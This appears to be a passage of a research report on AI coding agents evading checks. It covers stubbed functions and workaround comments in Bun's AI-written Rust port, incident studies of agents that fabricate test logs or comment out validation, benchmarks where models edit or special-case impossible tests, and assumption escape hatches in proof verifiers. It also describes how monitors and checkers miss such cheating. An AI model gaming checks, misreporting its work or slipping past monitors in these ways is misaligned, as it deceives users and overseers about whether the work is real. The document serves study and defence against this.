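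Most of the evidence comes from AI systems or from people with a stake in the result. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, bought Bun in December 2025. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun and now works at Anthropic, ran the port with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 and described it in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). Bun's audit of the unsafe code (2026), published on its website, is labelled "AI generated". The most detailed outside review, *How Bun PR #30412 (claude/phase-a-port) ports Zig to Rust* (2026) by the GitHub user michaellady, also relied on AI research agents, and michaellady had to correct an earlier version.

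### A translation that kept Zig's structure

Zig programmers must free memory themselves, and Bun regularly had bugs in which code used memory after freeing it or freed it twice. Safe Rust turns these into compiler errors. Sumner estimated that rewriting Bun in Rust by hand would take three engineers about a year, and set aside a week to test whether a new model could do it.

Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Sumner decided that the Rust should look like a mechanical translation, with the same functions and control flow, so that people who knew the Zig code could find their way around. Reducing the use of `unsafe` could wait until after the release.

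Up to 64 agents worked on the port at once. For each batch of code, one agent wrote it, two reviewed it and another applied the corrections. The port began on May 3, and Sumner merged it on May 14, once Bun's existing tests passed on every platform. The merge added about a million lines.

The agents followed a translation guide, which michaellady recovered from the project's history. In its final form it has several rules about escape hatches:

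- Unsafe code is fine where the Zig code was already unsafe, but every block needs a SAFETY comment.
- If the borrow checker objects, the agent may rearrange the code, but it must not use raw pointers just to silence the objection.
- An agent that can't translate something confidently should leave a TODO comment instead of guessing.
- Placeholder function bodies are forbidden.

Bun's maintainer accepted much of the unsafe code in advance. Under the first rule, that makes it legitimate even where safe code would have worked, though it may still be incorrect.

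The guide shows what the agents were allowed to do, which may differ from what they did. It also required a status note at the end of every file, but michaellady found one in only 1 of 1,448 files. The project deleted the guide from the code shortly before the merge, so anyone who reads only the finished code sees thousands of unsafe blocks without the rule that permitted them.

### How much unsafe code there is

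The total depends on what people search for. At the merge, michaellady counted 10,394 unsafe blocks and 1,077 unsafe functions. A search quoted in *AI and Rust triggers*, a thread on a FreeBSD forum, found 10,428 lines that open an unsafe block. A search for the bare word "unsafe", reported in *Bun is being ported from Zig to Rust*, a thread on a Zig forum, found 14,727 lines, but it also matched comments and names. Bun's audit lists 13,365 unsafe blocks for May 21, although its stated method was to count every `unsafe`. If that count included unsafe functions, they would explain part of the apparent increase of about 3,000 in a week.

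According to Sumner's figures from July, Bun had about 780,000 lines of Rust and about 13,000 `unsafe` keywords, or 17 per 1,000 lines. The unsafe blocks covered about 27,000 lines, which is 3.5% of the code (Sumner rounds this to 4%). Most of the blocks (78%) were one line long, and the rest averaged about six lines. This share of unsafe code is not extreme by human standards. About a quarter of the human-written crates with any unsafe code are at least 20% unsafe, though that figure counts compiler statements rather than lines.

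Whether 17 per 1,000 lines is a lot depends on what the code does. michaellady compares Bun with tokio, a Rust library for network programs, which has about 1,500 unsafe blocks, a seventh of Bun's total at the merge. But Bun is built around JavaScriptCore, a JavaScript engine written in C++, and embeds C and C++ libraries for encryption, databases and web traffic. Each call into any of this code needs `unsafe`.

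Bun's audit ran the same count on other runtimes written in Rust, which are a closer comparison. Unsafe code was denser in projects closer to C and C++. Its density was highest in a package that only connects Rust to a C++ engine, and lowest in a runtime with its own engine written in Rust. Bun keeps its bindings in the same codebase as everything else, while Deno, a rival runtime, keeps them in a separate package and writes much of the rest in TypeScript.

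Such choices can change the density a lot. Suppose a runtime has 2,000 unsafe blocks in 20,000 lines of bindings and 400 in its other 80,000 lines, which is 24 blocks per 1,000 lines overall. If the team moves the bindings to a separate repository, the density in the main one drops to 5 per 1,000 without any code becoming safer.

Bindings don't account for everything, though. In *Bun's Rust rewrite has been merged*, a discussion that tuananh started on the site Lobsters, a programmer who has worked on Deno's bindings describes how little unsafe code Deno has above the lowest layer. (The programmer mentions having done paid work for Deno.)

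### Which blocks could go

Bun's audit sorted the unsafe code by cause, by coding pattern and by what could replace it. Performance, the Zig original, and the boundary with C and C++ account for two-thirds of the total. The two most common of the 15 patterns, with 2,750 uses between them, are methods that work on their own object through a raw pointer, and casts that turn a read-only reference into a mutable one.

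Methods with raw pointers are what a direct translation from Zig produces. A made-up socket type shows the translation next to a safe alternative:

```rust
use std::cell::Cell;

struct ZigStyle { closed: bool }

unsafe fn close(this: *mut ZigStyle) {
    // SAFETY: the caller passes a socket that still exists.
    unsafe { (*this).closed = true; }
}

struct RustStyle { closed: Cell<bool> }

impl RustStyle {
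    fn close(&self) { self.closed.set(true); }
}
```

`Cell` lets code on a single thread change a value through an ordinary reference. The caller of the second version can't pass a socket that no longer exists, because the compiler would reject the call.

According to the audit, safe code could replace about 9,300 of the 13,365 uses of `unsafe` (70%), and the rest would have to stay. The audit counts a use as replaceable only if, after the change, safe code could no longer cause undefined behavior in a release build. Adding a check that runs only in debug builds doesn't qualify, nor does a wrapper that merely hides the unsafe block. Most of the unsafe code inherited from Zig is replaceable. Most calls into C and C++ are not, though they could sit behind safer interfaces.

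These figures are forecasts. Two AI classifiers read the code independently, and an adjudicator settled their disagreements. Only the figures for the four largest patterns were measured use by use, and the rest are estimates.

The audit also doesn't show whether the agents broke the rule about silencing the borrow checker. Zig code can hold several mutable pointers to the same object, so a cast from a read-only to a mutable reference may faithfully copy the original. It may also be a shortcut; a participant in *Bun is being ported from Zig to Rust* expected the model to bypass Rust's restrictions "in the laziest manner possible". Someone would have to compare each cast with the Zig code it replaced to find out.

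Sumner expected the number of unsafe blocks to fall as developers made the code more idiomatic, but the July count was close to May's. There appears to be no later published count. The first stable release in Rust came out on August 20 (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026, *Bun 1.4*), and *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) described a further update on October 10.

Unsafe blocks in any later count will be harder to attribute to Zig, because new features have no Zig original to copy. Piirainen reports in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* that Bun's main bot made 15,800 commits and Sumner made 790 in the month or so before the August release.

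### Safe functions that were not safe

Within days of the merge, a bug report on Bun's GitHub page (issue 30719) showed that the port failed basic checks by Miri, the interpreter that detects undefined behavior, and that safe code could trigger the fault. Random Chaos' *Bun's Rust rewrite ships undefined behavior, fails basic Miri checks* describes the example, which involves a type for file paths. In condensed form:

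```rust
let text: Box<[u8]> = b"/tmp/a.js".to_vec().into();
let path = PathString::init(&text);
drop(text);
path.slice();      // returns a reference to freed memory
```

A `PathString` stores the address of the text, but nothing in its type ties it to the text's lifetime. The compiler therefore lets the program free the text while the path is still in use.

*Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) describes one proposed fix, marking `init` as unsafe, which would increase the number of unsafe blocks because its callers would need them. A participant in the Lobsters discussion preferred to add a lifetime to the type, so that the compiler would reject the example. The translation guide may have prevented this, because it barred agents from giving a struct a lifetime parameter for a text field in the first phase of the port.

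*Bun gains Miri, fixes install dedupe, and tightens UB* (2026) records that by May 17, Bun's developers had added a command that runs Miri on selected crates and had fixed undefined behavior in a memory pool and in a function that reads files. In July, Sumner reported that the project's automatic checks ran Miri on a growing part of the code. The first step in the audit's plan was to repair unsound safe functions, which would not lower the number of unsafe blocks. A clean Miri run is limited evidence because Miri examines only particular executions, and Rust's documentation for the tool points out that it cannot establish that code is sound.

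Some of the port's worst faults were in functions that look entirely ordinary. Before the merge, an AI-run search examined the machine code of the release build and found 23 places where the program went on using an old value after JavaScript had been able to change it. One was a loop that waits for a condition:

```rust
fn wait_for(&mut self, done: &mut bool) {
    while !*done {
        self.tick();      // runs JavaScript, which may change `done`
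    }
}
```

The compiler relied on Rust's rule against a second reference to mutable data and read `done` only once, so the loop never ended if `done` was false at the start. Zig's ordinary pointers have no such rule. The function contains no `unsafe`, and the fault comes from other code that holds a second pointer to the same value. michaellady found that the project had fixed 22 of the 23 places. Several of the fixes use raw pointers, which adds unsafe code.

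As with the human-written crates, unsound functions like these are not by themselves a sign of evasion. Even Rust's standard library had some. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) reported that code written entirely in safe Rust could trigger undefined behavior through the library.

### Stubbed functions and long comments

The evasion that Sumner describes happened before the translated code compiled. On May 6 it had about 16,000 compiler errors. A script saved the errors to files, crate by crate, and the agents worked through them. According to Gergely's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, they worked from midnight until 11:30 a.m., partly while Sumner and the team slept.

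The instruction was to get all the crates to compile. Agents met it by stubbing out functions that had errors, which means replacing the body with a placeholder. Sumner doesn't show an example, but in Rust a stub can look like this:

```rust
fn read_lockfile(path: &[u8]) -> Result<Lockfile, Error> {
    todo!()
}
```

The compiler accepts `todo!()` in place of a value of any type, but the program crashes if it reaches the macro at run time. The macro is an escape hatch that doesn't involve `unsafe`, so none of the counts above would include it. An evaluator who searched the port for `unsafe` would have found thousands of blocks that the guide allowed and missed every `todo!()` stub.

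The instruction literally asked only for code that compiles, and stubs are a normal temporary measure in this kind of work. A programmer in the Lobsters discussion who converts C programs to Rust deliberately starts functions with `todo!()` and fills them in later. But the agents' overall task was to produce a working translation, and Sumner did not accept the stubs. Judged against that task, the stubs were evasive because they made the errors disappear but left functions that no longer did anything. The guide's ban on placeholders would settle the question, but it is unclear whether the ban was already in force when the agents wrote the stubs.

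The agents also began to write what Sumner calls "suspiciously long explanatory comments" about workarounds. Sumner does not describe the workarounds, so some of them may have used `unsafe`. Sumner responded by telling the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that took a paragraph to justify: "the code is wrong — fix the code". The reviewers were well placed to apply this rule because they ran in separate sessions, did not see the writing agents' reasoning, and had instructions to look for faults. Stubs and long comments are also easy to spot in a diff.

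Sumner reports that the stubs and the long comments stopped within a few hours of this change, but gives no counts from before and after. An agent could have satisfied the rule by keeping the workaround and shortening the comment. The merged code supports the claim about stubs, since michaellady found only one live use of `todo!()` or the similar `unimplemented!()` in the codebase.

The plan included another substitute for handling errors. Zig programmers write `catch unreachable` where they are sure that an error can't occur. In the guide, this becomes `.expect("unreachable")`, which compiles in Rust but crashes the program if the error does occur, much as a wrong non-null assertion can in TypeScript. michaellady counted 672 of these calls. An audit during the port had flagged about ten places where the error could now occur, because a function that never failed in Zig could fail in its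 Rust version.

In the last days before the port was merged, michaellady found, commits restored disabled tests and reverted other changes to the test suite. michaellady doesn't report why the tests had been disabled. By the merge, according to Sumner, no tests were skipped or deleted. At least one test failed for a harmless reason. It fed the parser 25,000 nested tables and expected an error, but the Rust version used less memory per level and parsed the input successfully.

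One placeholder number did remain in the merged code. Bun stores long filenames in blocks, and each block had room for 2,048 in the Zig code but only 64 in the Rust version, where a comment marked the value as temporary until a later phase supplied the real one. This lowered the limit on filenames from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects reached it and crashed. Sumner lists this among the port's 19 known regressions, all of which the project has since fixed.

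## Recorded cases of agents evading checks

A count of `unsafe`, `any` and suppressions would miss most recorded evasions by coding agents, just as it would miss the stubs in the Bun port. Users' incident reports give examples of evasion but don't show how often it happens. In controlled tests, the rate ranges from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and its instructions.

### Incidents that users reported

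In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) collected failures from the public issue trackers of 13 AI coding models and tools, including Claude Code. Three language models narrowed 16,586 issues to 789 candidates. Three people then read these and confirmed 547 as safety failures, meaning cases of unintended harm during ordinary work rather than under attack. They excluded setup errors, feature requests and bugs that had done no practical damage.

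The researchers developed 33 categories from these issues and from earlier papers, and one incident could belong to several. Before sorting most of the issues, the two annotators each labeled a trial set of 30 or 39, and their labels matched the first author's almost perfectly. Five categories bear on evasion:

| Category | What the agent does | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction violation | Breaks an explicit instruction | 221 |
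| Deception | Claims to have done something, without evidence that it did | 86 |
| Fabrication | Supports such a claim with forged evidence, such as a fake test log | 53 |
| False assurance | Presents flawed or unverified work as sound | 50 |
| Evasive repair | Hides an error, warning or failing test instead of correcting the bug | 13 |

Evasive repair is the closest to evasion as defined here, although it doesn't require an escape hatch. In one of the 13 cases, a Claude Code user had asked the agent to resolve type mismatches. The agent commented out the validation logic that caused the errors and left TODO notes. In a booking program, an edit of this kind could look like this:

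```diff
 function book(seats: string) {
-  if (seats > LIMIT) throw new Error("too many seats");
+  // TODO: restore this check
+  // if (seats > LIMIT) throw new Error("too many seats");
   return save(seats);
 }
```

The compiler had rejected a comparison of text with a number. The program now compiles, but it accepts a booking for any number of seats. Converting `seats` to a number would have fixed the fault. The diff contains no `any`, assertion or suppression.

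The agent in the real case wrote that it had been "taking shortcuts by commenting out code instead of properly fixing the issues". A language model's account of its own motives is weak evidence, but the edit is clear enough evidence of the shortcut on its own. Al Hasan and Biswas use the case as an example of medium severity, the level for silent damage.

Thirteen may be an undercount. Al Hasan and Biswas also judged what contributed to each incident, and they named "reward exploitation" as a factor in 122 of them. This means that the agent pursued a stand-in, such as a build that compiles, instead of the real goal. The type-mismatch case is also their example of this. But they had to infer causes from issue reports that rarely included a log of the agent's work, and some of the 122 may not involve a check.

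### Why the reports give no rate

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) searched a larger collection, 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. A language model found 6,623 descriptions of failures and sorted them into 23 categories. One category, "deceptive optimization", covers agents that appear to succeed without doing what the user wanted, and contains 127 descriptions (1.9%). In one, a user asked an agent to make failing tests pass, and the agent marked them to be skipped. In another, which did not involve code, an agent closed customer support tickets before the customers had confirmed that their problems were solved. Violations of instructions make up 13.0% of all the descriptions, and false accounts of the agent's own actions 10.3%.

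Evasive repair makes up 2.4% of Al Hasan and Biswas's incidents, close to the 1.9% on Reddit. Both figures are shares of complaints, and neither team knew how many tasks agents had completed without drawing a complaint. Thirteen reports could come from 20 evasions or from 20,000, depending on how often users noticed them. Al Hasan and Biswas warn that their data cannot support estimates of failure per task.

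Evasion is especially likely to go unreported because its immediate result is a passing check. Mittal and colleagues also described failures to 73 regular users of agents and asked whether they had experienced them. Of the 17 people asked about deceptive optimization, only 4 had experienced it, compared with 13 of the 16 asked about excessive flattery and apology. There was almost no correlation between how often Reddit users reported a type of failure and how many participants had experienced it (a rank correlation of 0.03). The participants' answers also leave out failures that nobody noticed.

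### Tests that no honest solution can pass

Researchers can avoid these problems by setting tasks where the honest outcome is to fail or to report a problem. For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took tasks from two established benchmarks: LiveCodeBench, which contains short programming problems, and SWE-bench, which contains real bugs in open-source projects. They had a language model alter the tests to contradict the task. In the "one-off" version, it changed the expected result of one test. In the "conflicting" version, it added a test that expected a different result from the same code.

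Zhong and colleagues told the agents not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if any of them were flawed. The agents had up to ten attempts, with feedback after each failure. Any pass counts as cheating, so an honest agent scores 0%.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the conflicting tasks, and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%. On the one-off LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-5 passed only 2.9%.

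GPT-5's 54% cheating rate on conflicting tests is better evidence of cheating than its 76% rate on altered tests. Zhong and colleagues discarded altered SWE-bench tests that the project's original fix could still pass, so the remaining ones contradict that fix. But bug reports often leave details open, and an agent might mistake a changed expectation for one of those details and meet it in good faith. That can't happen when two tests expect different results from the same code.

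The models of 2025 are now out of date. In September and October 2026, Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave seven newer models 20 small Python tasks. Each came with a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted it. For example, a function had to recognize palindromes regardless of punctuation, but one test expected it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". Ozer and Nti told the agents to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. Each model made 120 attempts:

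| Model | Cheated | Edited the test file | Changed the solution to fit the faulty test | Cheated but explained the conflict clearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 0 | 103 | 19 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 18 | 65 | 30 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 9 | 69 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0 | 120 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 0 | 83 | 70 |

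The two Claude models reported the faulty test in 238 of their 240 attempts. (Claude helped write the study's data-collection code, but Ozer and Nti released all the transcripts.)

Two language models read the agents' reasoning in the 467 cheating attempts and agreed that in 97% of them the agent had recognized the conflict, so few were misunderstandings. In 34% of the attempts, the agent had called its own approach a hack, hardcoding or cheating. The agents differed widely in what they then told the user. Kimi K3 usually explained the conflict and asked the team to correct the test. Gemini 3.6 Flash never explained it clearly.

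### How instructions change the rate

Ozer and Nti repeated the experiment with one added instruction, which told the models to leave a test failing if it contradicted the specification and to explain the conflict in the report. None of the seven models cheated in 280 attempts.

This complicates the first result, because the original instructions set two goals that no solution could meet together and didn't rank them. An agent that put the tests first was choosing one of the user's stated goals, so calling all 467 attempts evasive is debatable, though the agents that hid their choice are harder to defend.

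Clear instructions don't always prevent cheating. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems, the strictest wording that Zhong and colleagues tried reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%, but o3 still cheated on 33%. On the larger SWE-bench tasks, strict wording lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%. Letting agents stop and ask for a human helped more on these tasks, reducing GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, although Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

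Telling the agent that it had already failed and been criticized raised the cheating rate from 68% to 86% among the three models that cheated in Ozer and Nti's main experiment. A note that a human auditor would review every file change cut Kimi K3's cheating from 57 of 60 attempts to 26 of 60, but made little difference to Qwen and DeepSeek. Ozer and Nti had not planned these comparisons in advance, so these results are more tentative than the main results.

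Agents also copy each other's cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on programming problems with a faulty test. Working alone, 7% of agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. Once agents had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated. When Vaid told single agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who weren't told this.

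Rejecting the cheat was only a partial remedy. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the team's record still cheated. Developers at Zip had similarly copied `# type: ignore` from old files. An agent may therefore behave worse in a codebase full of workarounds than in a clean one.

Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which Vaid showed it an accepted cheat. This doesn't settle which developer's models are more honest, because in another experiment Vaid cites, the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

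### Rates that developers publish

*Reward Hacking* summarizes the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the developer's report on the model's abilities and risks. Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, or 20.0% with a prompt that discouraged cheating. The older Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45.0% without that prompt and 37.5% with it. The difference between these figures and the zeros in Ozer and Nti's experiment doesn't measure progress, because the problems and instructions were different.

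Anthropic also tested whether models describe their code honestly. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the June system card, in which 4.6% of Claude Fable 5's code summaries were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra describes a simulation closer to everyday work, with more than 54,000 internal tasks for the coding agent Codex. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. This doesn't show how common the flags were, since half as many could mean 5% of tasks instead of 10%, or 0.05% instead of 0.1%. The flags also cover more than evaded checks, and OpenAI notes that a model's awareness of being evaluated limits what the alignment tests can show.

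### What form the evasion takes

The cases so far, including those from Bun and the pull request studies, take six forms:

| Form | Recorded cases | Included in a count of `unsafe`, `any` and suppressions? |
|---|---|---|
| Language hatch | Bun's `unsafe` blocks and the `any` in agents' pull requests, but nobody has shown which were evasive | Yes |
| Suppression | Pohle's 26 avoidable suppressions, which look clumsy rather than evasive | Yes |
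| Edited or skipped test | 27 attempts in Ozer and Nti's experiment; the skipped tests on Reddit | No |
| Stub or disabled code | The type-mismatch case; the stubs in Bun | No |
| Swallowed exception | The ArchiveBox code that ignores every loading error, though its author's task is unknown | Only if a comment also silences the linter |
| Special-cased output | Many of the 440 attempts in Ozer and Nti's experiment that changed the solution | No |

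The last row covers code that returns the expected answer for the tested input without solving the general problem. Some of the 440 solutions instead passed the faulty test by dropping a rule the specification required.

Models differ in how they cheat. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, editing tests accounted for over 79% of the cheating by the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder. GPT-5 and o3 also special-cased inputs, changed how results compare with expected values, or made a function return different results from one call to the next. Making the test files read-only stopped the edits but not the other methods.

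A reviewer can spot an edited test in the list of changed files. Special-cased output is harder to spot, and in about a third of the cheating solutions in Ozer and Nti's experiment, the special case was written to look like a general rule. Zhong and colleagues used language models as monitors, which caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench problems but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks.

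Counting escape hatches would have exposed none of the 467 cheating attempts in Ozer and Nti's experiment. This result was inevitable because the agents faced faulty tests, and adding `any` or a suppression comment doesn't change what a program does when a test runs it. When the obstacle is a compiler or linter, an escape hatch is often the quickest way past it. The experiments therefore can't show how often agents use escape hatches evasively, and their transcripts would train a classifier mostly to recognize edited tests and special cases.

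Researchers could fill this gap by giving an agent a typed programming task that has no correct solution, which none of these studies did. For example, they could give it the name-badge function and a caller that sometimes omits the last name, and ask it to remove the crash without changing what the badge prints or who receives one. Because no correct patch exists, an honest agent would report the conflict, and submitting a non-null assertion as the fix would be evasive. Proof verifiers allow a similar test, because a false statement has no correct proof.

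## Escape hatches in machine-checked proofs

Most proof verifiers will accept even a false statement if the author assumes it without proof. Researchers who use agents to write proofs have had to build checks against this, and some report how often the checks caught something.

### Asserting a fact without proving it

Verifiers such as Verus, Dafny and Lean check a proof that a program meets its specification, a formal description of what the program should do. In Verus, which works on Rust code, a programmer states what a function requires of its inputs and ensures about its result, and Verus passes the resulting logical claims to an automatic solver. The solver often needs hints, such as a loop invariant, a fact that stays true each time a loop repeats. Dafny works similarly but has its own language. In Lean, the author builds the proof in steps, and a small core program called the kernel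 checks the result.

All three have escape hatches:

| Verifier | Escape hatch | What the verifier accepts unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Verus | `assume` | The stated fact |
| Verus | `admit` | Whatever remains to be proved at that point |
| Verus | `external_body` | A function's promised result, without a look at its body |
| Verus | `axiom` | A whole lemma (a helper theorem) |
| Dafny | `assume`, `{:axiom}` | A stated fact or a lemma |
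| Lean | `sorry`, `axiom` | A missing proof, or a new basic principle |

These features let authors state trusted facts about hardware, libraries and the environment, as Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues (2026), in *TLA-Verus*, explain. An agent can also use them on the very thing it was asked to prove. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026), which describes the training of a small model to write Verus proofs, gives an example much like this one:

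```rust
fn all_below(list: &[i32], limit: i32) -> (result: bool)
    ensures
        result == (forall|i: int| 0 <= i < list.len() ==> list[i] < limit),
{
    for k in 0..list.len() {
        if list[k] >= limit { return false; }
    }
    assume(forall|i: int| 0 <= i < list.len() ==> list[i] < limit);
    true
}
```

The `ensures` clause specifies that the function returns true exactly when every number in the list is below the limit. The loop is correct, but Verus can't prove that without an invariant. The author assumed the conclusion instead, and Verus reports success. It would still report success if somebody deleted the loop, leaving a function that returns true for every list. A proof without that assumption needs one more line at the top of the loop, an invariant stating that all the numbers before position `k` are below the limit.

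### Why the verdict is clearer

The non-null assertion in the name-badge function was legitimate if every caller supplied a last name. But the escape hatch in `all_below` defeats the task even though the code is correct, because the task was to prove that it is. A reviewer only needs to know that the assumption is new and that the task did not allow it, and doesn't have to find out whether it is true or what the author intended.

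A gap that the author declares is different. Lean users routinely write `sorry` where they intend to add a proof later. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) describes a project in which agents translate logic into Lean. In that project, a statement that matches its source counts as progress even if its proof is still `sorry`, but a fully proved statement that departs from the source must be reverted. The project explicitly does not treat the number of `sorry` placeholders as a measure of quality.

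### Comparing the task before and after

An agent can avoid proving a statement by changing it or assuming it, so a checker has to look for both. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* describes edits to the specification as the most common cheat. Its checker parses the versions of the program from before and after the model's edit and computes a fingerprint of each function's specification. It rejects the answer if a fingerprint has changed or a function has disappeared. It then finds every assumption keyword in both versions and rejects any the model added.

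Strelbytska and colleagues check Verus proofs about distributed systems in the same two steps. First, their comparison allows new lemmas but no changes to the code, specification or function signatures. Then they reject any assumption that was not already in the task. This permits assumptions that the task's owners included on purpose, which a simpler ban on the word `assume` would reject.

*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) relies more on scanning for forbidden constructs. It has 12,504 tasks in Dafny, Verus and Lean that require a model to write both the code and the proof. The Verus tasks mark each gap with `assume(false)` and the Lean tasks with `sorry`, so the verifier may accept a file even if the model leaves the placeholder in place. The Dafny and Verus prompts forbid such bypasses in capital letters. A script scans each answer, and if it finds a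 bypass, the model receives the error message and tries again, usually up to five attempts in total.

A grader can also make edits to the specification pointless. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) lets agents work on a full copy of a project but collects only the text between certain markers. It pastes that text into a fresh copy before compiling it, so any change elsewhere is discarded.

None of this helps if the agent can interfere with the checker. Strelbytska and colleagues run the agent that writes proofs, the agent that reviews them and the scripts that accept them under three different user accounts, so the proof-writing agent can't approve its own work. *ProsaBuddy* (2026), a system for proofs about real-time scheduling, audits each proof in a separate process that the proving agents' work cannot affect.

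### Lean's list of axioms

Lean offers a more reliable check than a text search. It can print every axiom that a theorem depends on, including those it inherits from other theorems:

```lean
theorem helper (n : Nat) : n + 0 = n := by sorry
theorem result (n : Nat) : n + 0 = n := helper n

#print axioms result    -- the list includes sorryAx
```

The theorem `result` contains no escape hatch, so searching its text would find nothing. The list still includes `sorryAx`, the axiom behind `sorry`, because `helper` uses it. Evans and colleagues could only approximate this kind of tracing for unsafe Rust code, since they often couldn't tell which function a call would reach.

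Ye and colleagues use the command to grade Vero, a benchmark of 43 Lean projects that they adapted from real software. Agents have to prove 2,705 specifications, and in one of the two modes they also write the code. The grader prints the axioms behind each theorem and accepts only the three that are standard in Lean:

- `Classical.choice` provides an element of any type that has one;
- `propext` treats two statements as equal if each implies the other;
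- `Quot.sound` treats related objects as equal once an author has grouped them together.

A theorem that depends on `sorryAx` counts as unfinished, and one that depends on any other axiom fails. The benchmark's curators can approve extra axioms for a particular project, and the published version records them.

*Growing an Agent/Prover Interface* (2026) describes an equivalent check for Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq. The checker confirms that the theorem statement is unchanged, recompiles the file alone in a clean directory, and compares the theorem's assumptions with a list of axioms from the standard library.

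### How often the checks caught something

Vero's axiom check rejected 368 results. If that total covers all four agents in both modes, it is 1.7% of 21,640 results. Four of the 43 projects account for 232 of the rejections.

The usual cause of these rejections was `native_decide`, a legitimate Lean tactic that settles a claim by running compiled code, and most of the rejected proofs were not attempts to pass off a false claim. Lean's kernel does not check the computation, so anyone who relies on the proof must also trust the compiler, and Lean records this as an extra axiom. GPT-5.5, for example, used the tactic to show that, in a 58-character encoding, converting each character's number to the character and back returns the same number. That is true, but the proof does not meet the benchmark's standard.

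This affects how to read another of Ye and colleagues' figures. The grader rejected as cheating 14% of the specifications that GPT-5.5 failed to prove at its highest reasoning setting. In the mode where GPT-5.5 also wrote the code, it left 343 specifications unproved, and 14% of those would be about 48. The encoding project alone accounts for 28 rejections of this kind in that mode.

The rate also depends on how much an agent attempts, because an agent can't cheat on a proof it leaves blank. Claude Opus 4.8 left 1,095 specifications unproved in the same mode. It had not attempted 1,074 of them, and the grader rejected the other 21 for their axioms.

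Strelbytska and colleagues tested eleven models on an older benchmark of 150 short Verus functions and on two versions of 40 much longer tasks of their own. Each model attempted each task three times. The team examined the attempts at tasks that a model failed all three times. On the short functions, 5% of these attempts ended with a proof that Verus accepted but the checker rejected because the model had edited the task's code or specification. On the longer tasks, the share was 0% to 1%.

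The longer tasks gave models much less opportunity, because the model returned only the body of the proof and the grader supplied the rest of the file. On the short functions, the model returned the whole file.

The share on the short functions was 27% for GPT-5.6 Terra (18 of 66 failed runs) and zero for Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, but those three had only 21 failed runs between them because they solved almost everything. A rejected edit could also be a clumsy attempt to repair the code, so these figures are upper limits for deliberate cheating among the runs examined. The breakdown has no separate category for added assumptions.

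Bursuc and colleagues checked for cheating that their scan had missed by reading five random successful answers for each combination of language and task source, at most about 125 in all. They found none, but a sample of that size could miss cheating that occurs in 2% of successful answers.

Cheating becomes a larger problem when researchers train a model on proofs that a verifier has accepted, because every cheat the verifier misses becomes a training example. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* warns that without a filter the model will "cheat more and more", and it found smaller models especially prone to this. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) reports that a model in training learned to write fake Lean proofs that compile. Its developers caught the fakes by comparing the structure of each problem with that of the submitted proof.

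### What the checks miss

An agent can make a proof trivial by adding or changing definitions. The statement reads the same as before, but some of its terms no longer mean what the author intended. The proof still compiles and depends only on standard axioms.

Ye and colleagues added another layer of checks to Vero for this. Rules flag suspicious new definitions. The grader rejects some clear-cut patterns automatically, and an AI judge reads the code around the remaining definitions to decide whether they are legitimate. During the benchmark's development, one submission proved its theorems about one version of a shortest-path function, while the compiled program ran another. The program's output matched the reference on all 20,440 test graphs, so ordinary testing would not have exposed the substitution.

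An AI judge is a weaker safeguard than a list of axioms because it can misread the code. The monitors that Zhong and colleagues tested missed much of the cheating in large coding projects, and an AI judge of proofs may not do better.

The checks also don't test whether the original specification is adequate. Among the successful answers that Bursuc and colleagues read, about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had specifications poorly translated from another language. A model that proves a weak specification has done what it was asked, but the proof guarantees less than readers may think.

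If agents write the theorem statements themselves, there is no trusted original to compare them with. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes agents translating a theorem of quantum complexity theory into Lean. A translated theorem can compile even if one of its hypotheses assumes the conclusion. The project combined five checks with a review of the mathematical meaning, and revised its instructions and checks in 74 commits within about a month.

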